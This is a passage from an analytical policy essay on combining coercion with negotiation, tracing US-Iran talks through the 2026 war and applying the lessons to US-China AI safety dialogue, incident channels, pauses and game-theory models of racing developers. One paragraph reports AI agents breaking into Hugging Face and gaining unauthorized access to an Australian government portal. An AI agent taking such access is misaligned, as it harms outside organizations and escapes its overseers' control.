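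Iran gave an assurance that it would not seek material for a bomb, and on February 27 al-Busaidi publicly called this a "very important breakthrough". The United States and Israel attacked the next morning. They killed Khamenei and, later, Ali Larijani, a senior official who had taken part in the negotiations.

American officials said that Iran had not been negotiating seriously, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Two experts interviewed in DW's *Why did diplomacy fail between the US and Iran?* (2026) disagreed about the talks. Marcus Schneider, of Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, thought they could never have succeeded because Washington was asking for near-complete surrender. Diba Mirzaei, an Iran specialist in Hamburg, thought they had been serious, and saw al-Busaidi's statement as an attempt to show what the United States would lose by attacking. The public record does not show who is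 right, and the participants' accounts are not neutral evidence, since mediators have an interest in sounding hopeful and attackers in sounding as if they had no choice.

Iran negotiated again within weeks, this time during the bombing. In late March it rejected a 15-point American proposal that Pakistan had delivered, and countered with demands that included an end to the attacks, guarantees against future ones and reparations. A ceasefire began on April 8. Talks in Islamabad failed on April 12, and the United States then blockaded Iranian shipping. Iran had already restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, so each side was now putting economic pressure on the other.

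On June 17, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. In its first paragraph, both governments promised "to refrain from the threat or use of force against each other", according to Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026). Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed that its enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all its sanctions and to develop, with regional partners, a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran's economy. The two sides left enrichment, the schedule for ending sanctions and most other difficult questions to a final deal, which they were supposed to reach within 60 days.

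Trump undermined the promise not to threaten force from the beginning, telling reporters that if Iran failed to comply, "we go back to bombing", PBS reported. The ceasefire broke down on July 8 after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and intermittent fighting followed. The August 17 deadline passed without a final deal. *Islamabad MoU* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, called the American signature "hollow from the start", but Iran's attacks on shipping had also violated the spirit of the agreement.

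### Where matters stood in December 2026

The two governments had no final agreement and were not formally negotiating, but they were still in contact. Vice President JD Vance wrote to Tehran in the fall to propose direct talks. Araghchi welcomed the letter on October 31 but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". Trump's party then lost the midterm elections, and Vance blamed the war for the loss. On November 9, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported quiet contacts aimed at avoiding another major round of fighting. Three days later, Trump wrote that the United States didn't need a deal and told Vance to focus on crime and corruption in American cities.

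In early December, Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States but had never left the negotiating table. He said Washington could earn Iran's trust either by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks on those demands (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

Inspectors had not been able to enter the bombed nuclear sites for about a year and a half. In the preceding quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, last reported at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. It had also seen regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believed Iran was storing some of the uranium.

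Grossi proposed that inspections return in small steps. Iran replied in November that it could not even discuss this in the current security situation (APA's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026)). It also objected to an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear program, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy to the agency, argued that anyone who blamed Iran for the loss of monitoring was confusing cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning and that Iran was stonewalling.

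Iran's security argument has some merit. The attackers could learn from an inspector's report what had survived at a bombed site, and they had already attacked again in 2026. But Iran also benefits from the uncertainty, because its rivals must assume it might still use the missing uranium for a bomb. Iran's refusal is consistent with both motives, and its officials have good reason to mention only security.

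### Returning to the table is not accepting terms

Iran's behavior doesn't support a strong version of the case against attacking during talks, which is that the target will never believe another offer. Iran returned to Vienna within days in 2021, to Geneva within eight months of the 2025 strikes, and to negotiations through Pakistan during a war that had killed its supreme leader. In December 2026 its foreign minister was still describing the conditions under which he would talk.

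However, a state can deeply distrust its attacker and still attend talks, because attending requires very little trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that another attack would do Iran 100 units of harm, and that Iran puts the chance of one at 90 percent if it stays away from talks and 85 percent if it attends. Attending then reduces the expected harm by 5 units, which easily justifies sending a delegation. Now suppose that giving up enrichment would do Iran 30 units of harm and lower the chance of attack only from 85 to 65 percent. That reduces the expected harm from an attack by 20 units, so Iran refuses. If Iran believed that a deal would cut the chance to 25 percent, the reduction would be 60 units and it would accept.

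What Iran agreed to after each attack is better evidence than its attendance.

| Talks after an attack | Pressure on Iran at the time | What Iran accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, from April 2021 | American sanctions | A near-final draft, but no deal |
| Geneva, February 2026 | American and UN sanctions, protests at home, a military buildup | A promise not to seek bomb material, according to Oman, but no end to enrichment |
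| Islamabad, April 2026 | A fragile ceasefire | Nothing |
| The June 2026 memorandum | A naval blockade | Dilution of its uranium in principle, with the details left for later |

The memorandum contains Iran's largest concession, but Iran was also receiving a great deal and had leverage in the strait. Andrea Stricker, an analyst critical of the agreement, told Fortune (2026) that Iran had simply put in "its wish list". In The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026), an American official described the terms as a dial, with sanctions relief increasing as Iran's behavior improved. Both are partly right, because the benefits were large but most would come only after a final deal. Neither side got far enough to find out whether the other would deliver.

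Iran's refusal to end enrichment is weak evidence about the effect of the attacks. Iran made the 2015 deal only after Washington accepted limited enrichment, so it might have refused to stop entirely even if it had trusted every American promise.

Iran's other demands changed more. In 2021 and 2022, it wanted a guarantee against another American withdrawal. In the spring of 2025, its reported proposal was mostly about oil, frozen money and sanctions. By March 2026 it wanted guarantees against attack, and the memorandum began with a mutual promise not to use force. A binding UN Security Council resolution was also supposed to back the final deal. This sequence suggests that the attacks made Iran care more about guarantees against force but didn't end its interest in a deal. War would make any country ask for such guarantees, so Iran's request doesn't prove that it would have accepted American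 terms if the guarantees had been given.

### What sanctions and domestic politics explain

Sanctions and the threat of war had already pushed Iran into talks in 2025, before that year's attacks. Khamenei at first refused Trump's invitation, but reportedly changed his mind after advisers warned that war and the worsening economy could bring down the government. The February 2026 talks began after the government had violently suppressed mass protests, and while a large American fleet threatened Iran. Iran may therefore have returned to talks after the June strikes because it badly needed relief, not because it had regained trust.

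Sanctions also help to explain Iran's limits on inspection. The 2021 restrictions followed a timetable that the Iranian parliament had tied to American sanctions, and the blackout in April didn't change it. The Cairo arrangement of September 2025, reached less than three months after the bombing, showed that Iran was willing to discuss inspections until UN sanctions returned. But inspectors could visit Iran's declared enrichment plants before June 2025, and afterward they could not enter the bombed ones. Sanctions had never cut off access that completely, so the attacks probably account for much of the loss.

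The 2026 war changed who made decisions in Iran. It killed the supreme leader and an experienced negotiator, and by November American officials were unsure who led Iran's team. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, had negotiated the memorandum, but Mohsen Rezaei, the head of the Supreme National Security Council, had a growing role. Rezaei presented Vance's letter as a sign of Iran's victory. A divided leadership could make Iran slower to accept an offer, even one that most of its officials believed. Washington was also inconsistent, since the president announced that he had lost interest in a deal soon after the vice president had proposed talks.

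### An ally that attacks and a patron that negotiates

In all three cases, Iran was negotiating with the United States while Israel, America's ally, opposed the deal under discussion or doubted that Iran would honor it. The United States denied any part in the 2021 blackout. But its defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, was visiting Israel at the time and appeared with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu the next day, as Good Morning America (2021) reported. Zarif wrote that any power that knew of the attack or acquiesced in it was an accomplice. Iran returned to the talks in Vienna even though it had no way to check the American denial.

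On the first night of Israel's attack in June 2025, Rubio denied American involvement. Nine days later, American bombers joined the campaign. That November, Trump told reporters that he had been in charge of Israel's opening attack. If that was true, Rubio's denial was misleading. Even if Trump was exaggerating, his claim gave Iran a reason to doubt the next American denial.

In 2026, American officials contradicted one another within two days about whether Israel's plans had led the United States to attack. Rubio said on March 2 that the United States had known Israel was about to attack and that Iran would retaliate against American forces, so it struck first to reduce its own losses. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said Israel was determined to act "with or without American support". Trump denied that Israel had forced his hand and said, "I might have forced Israel's hand" (Fortune,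 2026). Araghchi replied to Rubio that the United States had entered "a war of choice on behalf of Israel", according to The Jerusalem Post.

Rubio's and Trump's accounts both make American promises of restraint less credible. If Rubio was right, Israel could draw the United States into an attack even while American envoys were arranging the next meeting, so Washington could sincerely promise restraint and still break its promise. If Trump was right, Washington chose to attack a government it was negotiating with. Under either account, an Iranian official could conclude that attending talks gave his country little protection.

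One argument for dividing the roles is that the ally can make refusal look dangerous while its patron offers a way out without making threats itself. The patron must then show that it can hold the ally back once the target complies. In 2012, the United States withheld aircraft and bombs that Israel needed for a strike. It gave Iran no comparable evidence that it could restrain Israel in 2025 or 2026, when it ended up fighting beside Israel.

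The ceasefire of April 2026 ran into the same problem almost at once. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced that it covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Iran's ally Hezbollah, but Netanyahu and Trump said it did not. A few hours later, Israel carried out its heaviest strikes on Lebanon since the war began, and Iranian media said that Iran had paused shipping through the strait in response. In June, the negotiators named Lebanon explicitly in the memorandum and had the United States, Iran "and their allies in the current war" declare an end to military operations, but only the American and Iranian presidents signed it.

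## Does the Iranian experience apply to the United States and China?

Iran had no nuclear weapons and was bargaining with the United States, which could bomb it at little risk to American territory. A state agency ran Iran's enrichment program, and international inspectors counted the centrifuges. The United States and China are in a very different position. Some of the differences would make it harder to combine coercion with safety cooperation, and others would make it easier.

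### Nuclear-armed equals

American bombers struck Fordow in 2025 without putting any American city in serious danger. An American strike on a data center in China, or a Chinese strike on one in the United States, could start a nuclear war. The threat of an open attack is therefore less credible, and a government determined to do damage would probably choose covert sabotage. This makes it harder to combine coercion with offers of cooperation, because it is difficult to promise an end to secret attacks.

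Promises should be somewhat easier to believe between equals, as Pauly argues. When the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, an ally is also less likely to attack on its own, as Israel did against Iran.

In the earlier example, punishment would do 100 units of harm, and the target put its chance of being punished at 80 percent if it defied the threat and 60 percent if it complied. The threat was therefore worth 20 units, the expected harm the target would avoid by complying. A target that is the coercer's equal might put the two chances at 50 and 10 percent. It would have less to fear in both cases, but the threat would be worth 40 units.

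These figures are invented. A rival of equal power may also lose more by complying than Iran did. Iran had always said it didn't want a bomb, so it could accept limits without giving up a declared goal. President Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

### Hitting back in kind

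After Stuxnet, Iran expanded enrichment and, in 2026, attacked shipping and data centers in the Gulf. It could not retaliate by setting back an American bomb program, because the United States had built its bomb decades earlier. The United States and China, however, could each respond to sabotage of their AI projects by sabotaging the other's.

After an exchange of sabotage, both countries might be rebuilding at once, each afraid of the next attack and tempted to cut testing. The state that began the sabotage would have put its own safety margin at risk as well as its rival's, which gives each side a reason not to start. The shared risk also suggests a bargain in which each side stops as long as the other does. Such a promise is easier to believe than a one-sided pledge.

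But a mutual truce can break down by mistake. If two states observe a truce and each has a serious innocent fault in one month out of five, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one fault within three months is 74 percent. With a single target, it took six months to reach that chance. Either government might mistake such a fault for an attack and retaliate. Two equal powers therefore have a greater need than Iran did for a quick way to ask each other what happened.

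### Companies instead of a state program

Iran's government could slow its nuclear program by ordering its own agency to stop installing centrifuges, as it apparently did in 2013. In the United States and China, however, private companies build most frontier AI. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, but neither government makes the daily decisions about testing and release.

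This makes a combined strategy harder, because companies hurry for reasons that a foreign government can't remove. In the launch model used earlier, a developer facing a hazard of 5 percent a month launched with a 20 percent risk of an accident. Suppose 3 points of that hazard come from competitors at home and 2 from the rival state. If the rival state halves its share, the total hazard falls to 4 percent a month and the accident risk to about 17 percent. Even if the foreign threat disappeared, the developer would still accept a 13 percent risk of an accident.

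Companies also hold most of the knowledge that a government might want to offer. Two of the leading American ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, restrict access to their products in China, though both have called for cooperation with China on safety.

### What each side can see

The 2015 nuclear deal mostly set numerical limits that inspectors could check, such as the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment. There is no comparable measure of whether an AI project is dangerous. Computing power is the nearest substitute, but a developer can rent it in another country, so a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show whose model is being trained there. It would be hard for a coercing state to confirm that its target had slowed down, or for the target to confirm that sabotage had stopped.

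Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to download, whereas most leading American models are closed. An American laboratory can therefore test a released Chinese model for dangerous faults without asking permission, which was never possible with an Iranian centrifuge. Such testing would come too late to prevent an accident during development, and it would not cover models that the developer keeps to itself.

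### A danger that both may share

Washington mainly feared that Iran's nuclear program would succeed. An accident at an Iranian enrichment plant would have harmed Iran far more than the United States. Safety help was a minor part of the 2015 deal.

With AI, each country also has reason to fear the other's failures. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. Neither incident involved China, but both affected outside organizations, and the June incident affected another country. A state that could be hurt by its rival's accident has a self-interested reason to offer safety help, so the rival can believe the offer without assuming it is generous.

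This difference from Iran favors a combined strategy more than any other, but only if leaders on both sides think the danger is real. In September 2026, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state media dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering meant to help the United States (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). A government that thinks its rival invented the danger will see an offer of safety help as a trick to slow its own AI project.

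### Pressure so far: chips and accusations

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

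Before the September summit, Washington also expanded its restrictions on Chinese AI models and robotics and let a new 12.5 percent tariff take effect, according to Wang and Overholt's *China-US Summit Diplomacy Advances Despite Growing Technology Friction*, written for clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. Beijing chose not to respond with tariffs and kept discussing what the summit might produce. On September 8, American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. China called the accusation "groundless".

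China has applied economic pressure too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs. The United States was still trying to restore normal supplies when Xi visited Washington in September 2026.

Chip controls differ from coercion as usually understood because Washington has not publicly named a safety measure that would restore China's access to the best chips. The controls are meant to keep China behind whether its developers are careful or reckless, so they give those developers no reason to do more safety testing. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips because it was building up its own industry, which he thought was many years behind.

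### From Geneva to Washington

The Geneva talks of May 2024, where China pressed for an end to the chip controls, didn't become a regular series. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea of regular talks, but it is unclear how much the two sides settled there. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and Iran, but not AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the two governments had agreed to new talks on AI safety after the summit, with few details. Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders had discussed the idea without formalizing it. Fudan University's center on AI governance (2026) wrote in a commentary that the visit had brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework"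 for discussion.

Washington was also applying pressure at the time. In the weeks before the visit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Axios attributed such moves to officials who wanted to undercut the case for better relations.

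On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. Bessent said afterward that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to China's account of the visit (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

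### Shenzhen, and two versions of the same talks

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging best practices would be a modest form of the safety cooperation that a combined strategy would offer.

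Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set some minimum safety rules for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that used AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how this would work. Trump's support for safety rules also had limits. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had rejected global regulation of AI.

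China's official account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. The two governments' accounts differ on several points.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue agreed in September | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | They agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
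| Its next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Military AI, at Shenzhen | Humans must take part in decisions on major operations | Not mentioned separately from human control of AI in general |
| The incident channel, at Shenzhen | Bessent had presented it beforehand as part of the dialogue | Not mentioned |

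The difference in names matters less than it might seem, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the president signed an order on September 29 to replace the older term. The American name therefore doesn't mean that China has agreed to discuss the far more capable systems that most researchers call superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the American claim that Xi had accepted the term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text.

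The difference over military AI is more important. Bessent described a specific commitment, whereas the Chinese account contains only a general principle. The two leaders may well have agreed on more than Beijing published, but they will have no common text to consult if they later dispute what they promised.

### Has the dialogue met?

The two governments have held at least one exchange on AI. China's Commerce Ministry said on September 24 that He and Bessent had held the first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, 华尔街见闻 reported. Both governments then referred to the "next" exchange in their September statements, which suggests they counted the New York meeting as the first.

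Little is public about what the officials discussed there. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, after several on trade. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the officials talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

It is less certain that the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue. But as of early December, no clear public record showed that officials or technical experts had met separately, or that anyone had used the incident channel. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would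 happen after an alert.

Neither government publicly made the dialogue conditional on chip controls. The September announcements contain no such condition, and Bessent said in November that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use. The subjects are still connected in practice, because the same two officials led the talks on tariffs and on AI, and the Commerce Ministry said they would handle the follow-up through the trade consultations. China could therefore raise chips whenever it wanted. It may also have agreed to discuss AI partly to protect the trade truce, which the leaders extended by two months in September.

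### How Chinese officials and scholars see the talks

Chinese officials tend to support safety talks but object to the restrictions that accompany them. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. The day before, the Foreign Ministry had criticized an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. The ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

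Amodei's essay came close to a combined strategy. He wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress, but also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. This reaction suggests that an offer of cooperation can lose much of its appeal when the same document includes a plan to hold the other side back. It is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would treat a private offer, because the newspaper was writing for the public and Amodei doesn't speak for Washington.

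Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more optimistic. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he distinguishes competition over chips, computing power and models from risks both countries face, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents. He says an alert system would require the two countries only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other strategically. It would need named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures, which could help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

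George Chen, a partner at the American consultancy The Asia Group, thinks China sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main obstacle. He expects cooperation only on certain common interests and says the substance will come after the two sides have built trust. Sun hopes an alert system can work before then. Both could be right, because a government can report a loose AI agent without much trust but would need much more to let foreigners test an unreleased model.

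### American reasons for talking

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believed before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries, because this would give others political room to work. The summits have achieved something by that modest standard.

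Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, gave a different reason at a public event in July. She argued that talking to Chinese officials shows the United States where China's AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. Without dialogue, she said, Washington would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

A former American official openly argued that one benefit of a safety dialogue is learning about a rival's weaknesses. Her argument may help persuade skeptical Americans to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little in them. Iran suspected that inspectors' reports were helping saboteurs choose targets and measure damage. The American official made her argument before anyone had attacked an AI project.

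Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who studies AI governance, thinks both governments could easily create an alert system but doubts that they would use it well. He also notes that companies have no part in the plan. They would usually be the first to know about an incident, so an alert could reach the other country only after a company had told its own government.

### From economic pressure to sabotage

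The events of 2026 show that AI safety talks can continue alongside economic pressure. The United States accused Chinese companies of theft twelve days before the New York meeting and tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China attended both. But the talks have so far required little of either side. Neither is known to have shared a test, reported an incident or changed how its developers work because of them. China also had tariffs, soybean sales and Taiwan to discuss, so its attendance is poor evidence that it valued the safety cooperation.

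Sabotage would test China's willingness to cooperate on AI safety much more severely than chip controls do. Chip controls are public, so a Chinese company can read the rules and plan around them. They keep the company from buying some equipment but don't damage its existing data centers and models. A company that had been secretly sabotaged would have reason to distrust American testing tools and to keep its failures secret. As far as is known, China has never had to decide whether to continue AI safety talks after such sabotage.

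The closest parallel in recent US-China relations is from May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington called the bombing an accident, but many in China did not believe it. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward. Beijing suspended military exchanges and arms control talks, but that November it concluded a major trade agreement with the United States.

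After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China cut off security talks first and returned to the trade talks within months. If it reacted the same way to sabotage of an AI project, the leaders might still meet to discuss tariffs while the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods stopped. However, bombing an embassy is different from sabotaging a technology project, and one case can't settle what China would do today.

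## How could an offer be made believable while pressure continues?

To make its offer believable, the coercing state has to lower the target's fear of being attacked even if it complies, without making defiance look safe. It would stop its attacks but keep the means to resume them, and it would maintain other pressure such as chip controls. The evidence on how to do this comes from arms control, game theory and early engineering work.

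### A declared pause

In a declared pause, the coercing state says publicly how long it will hold off, which attacks the promise covers, and what would end the pause early. The promise has to set a minimum period. Before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the White House said a decision would come within two weeks. That gave Iran no protection, because the decision could come at any time before the deadline.

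A state that denies sabotaging its rival can't announce that it will stop, but it can sign a mutual pledge without admitting anything. Such a pledge is no easier for the rival to check, though. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets, which China had always denied doing. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun about a year before the pledge, and American officials later accused China of violating it.

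A pause also gives the target time to either test or rebuild out of sight. The coercing state will therefore want a short pause, while a target deciding whether to test properly needs a long one. They could compromise on a 60-day pause and extend it each time both sides pass a check.

### Threats tied to specified conduct

A threat against "dangerous AI" leaves the target guessing which work would be safe from coercion. If the coercing state instead threatens only training runs that exceed a stated size and skip agreed tests, it also implies that it will leave other work alone.

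Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training and track chips to check compliance. They want to halt dangerous progress, but a coercing state could use similar measurable limits for a narrower demand.

Computing power is easier to measure than how carefully a developer tests its models, but a developer can stay under the computing limit and still test badly. Better algorithms will also make smaller training runs more dangerous, so the coercing state will want to lower the limit later. The target will see that as the second demand it feared. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance when to review the limit and who would decide.

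The threat should also stay separate from other quarrels. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington kept chip export controls out of the talks when it proposed AI incident alerts to China in September 2026. The controls stayed in place, but China didn't have to settle the chip dispute before discussing accidents.

### Small steps and costly signals

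In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the Cold War that he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the other does, and invites a concession in return. It keeps its weapons throughout, so it can still defend itself if the other side doesn't reciprocate. If the other side does, the next concession is larger.

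President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Kennedy's announcement may have been only part of the reason, since the two governments had already been negotiating and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both.

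Splitting a bargain into small steps reduces the trust a state needs to begin. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a single large bargain if its rival kept it and lose 200 if the rival cheated. The state should accept only if it thinks the rival is more than 67 percent likely to be honest. If the bargain is instead split into ten equal steps, the state gains 10 from each step the rival honors and loses 20 if the rival cheats, at which point the state stops. If a dishonest rival would cheat at the first step, the state should begin if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to be honest.

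A patient rival that planned to cheat would wait for the most valuable step. If all ten steps were worth the same, waiting would do little harm, because the rival would have delivered nine steps' worth of benefits first. But if the first nine steps were worth only 2 each and the last one 82, the state would again need almost 60 percent confidence. A plan that begins with hotlines and ends with access to secret models has this weakness.

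The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture builds trust only if a state that secretly meant to attack again would be unwilling to make it. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union made concessions that an aggressive state would have avoided. In December 1988, for instance, it announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

A coercing state could make its offer more believable by revealing one of its hidden ways into the target's network. Suppose the trust this earns is worth 25 to the state. A state that planned more sabotage might value the access at 40 and keep it, while one that had finished might value it at 10 and give it up. The target could then infer from the disclosure that the sabotage was over. Revealing an old access route worth 5 would prove nothing, because both kinds of state would give it up.

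Safety information given without conditions is usually weak evidence of good intentions, because a state that intended to attack again would also want the target's AI to stay under control and might send the same warning. The information can still prevent an accident, and a target that finds it accurate has some reason to read the next message. Attaching conditions would delay the warning without making it stronger evidence.

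### Stopping in turn or stopping together

Osgood's steps come one after the other, but two rivals could also act on the same day. Which works better depends on how quickly each can see what the other has done. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this choice with a model of two competing AI developers.

In this model, both developers advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. More advanced technology brings more profit, but while either developer continues, it risks a disaster that would end both developers' profits. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the chance that the rival is rational and will stop once it sees that the other developer has stopped.

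Developers can stop in turn, with one going first and hoping that the other will notice and follow. They can also agree to stop on the same date, but then each is tempted to continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the numbers in their illustration, treating one unit of time as a year. Payoffs are in years of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1.2, stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.7, and both stopping at the same time is worth 10.

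| | News takes two years on average | News takes six months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from stopping first, if the rival will follow | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Payoff from waiting for proof, if the rival stops on the agreed date | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust needed to stop first | 17% | 8% |
| Trust needed to stop together | 9% | 18% |

If developers stop one after the other, faster news means the first to stop spends less time exposed, so less trust is needed. Stopping together requires more trust when news is faster, because each developer loses less by ignoring the agreed date and waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

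Better monitoring can therefore do harm until news travels fast enough. In the same illustration, if trust is low, with each developer thinking the other about 8 percent likely to be rational, they can stop together when news takes more than about 28 months, or one after the other when it takes less than about seven months. Between those delays, neither method works, and both race until disaster. Much higher trust reduces this danger. If each thinks the other 50 percent likely to be rational and news takes two years, two rational developers have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

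Clark, in *Import AI 468*, takes from the paper that a slowdown needs both trust and tools for checking. That is right as an eventual goal, but the model also suggests that a modest improvement in checking can break up an agreement that depended on a common date. For a coercing state and its target, the model supports starting with a simultaneous pause, while neither can see much of what the other is doing, and taking turns only after monitoring has become fast.

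The paper notes that its model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. But the developers in the model never attack each other, whereas a state can resume both training and sabotage. The later paper by the same two economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets developers start again after slowing down. Restraint can then last because each side knows that if it cheats, the other will go back to racing. A coercing state could use the threat of renewed racing, rather than new attacks, against minor cheating.

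Hidden progress weakens that threat. If safety knowledge advances at half the speed of racing, a developer that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of racing before its rival can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside a developer could let the rival respond sooner.

### Neutral states and scientific bodies

A target may accept a testing program from a neutral university even if it would refuse the same program from the government that attacked it. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had paused its tests and wanted to prove it, while the American government had declined to join the pause. The scientists could collect evidence without either government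 first accepting the other's terms.

A neutral body can also remove the need for an accusation. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for an AI inspection organization modeled partly on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The organization would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. The proposal makes the trigger automatic because states have historically not demanded special inspections of violators protected by a great power. This would also help after sabotage, because the target would probably see any accusation from its attacker as a pretext.

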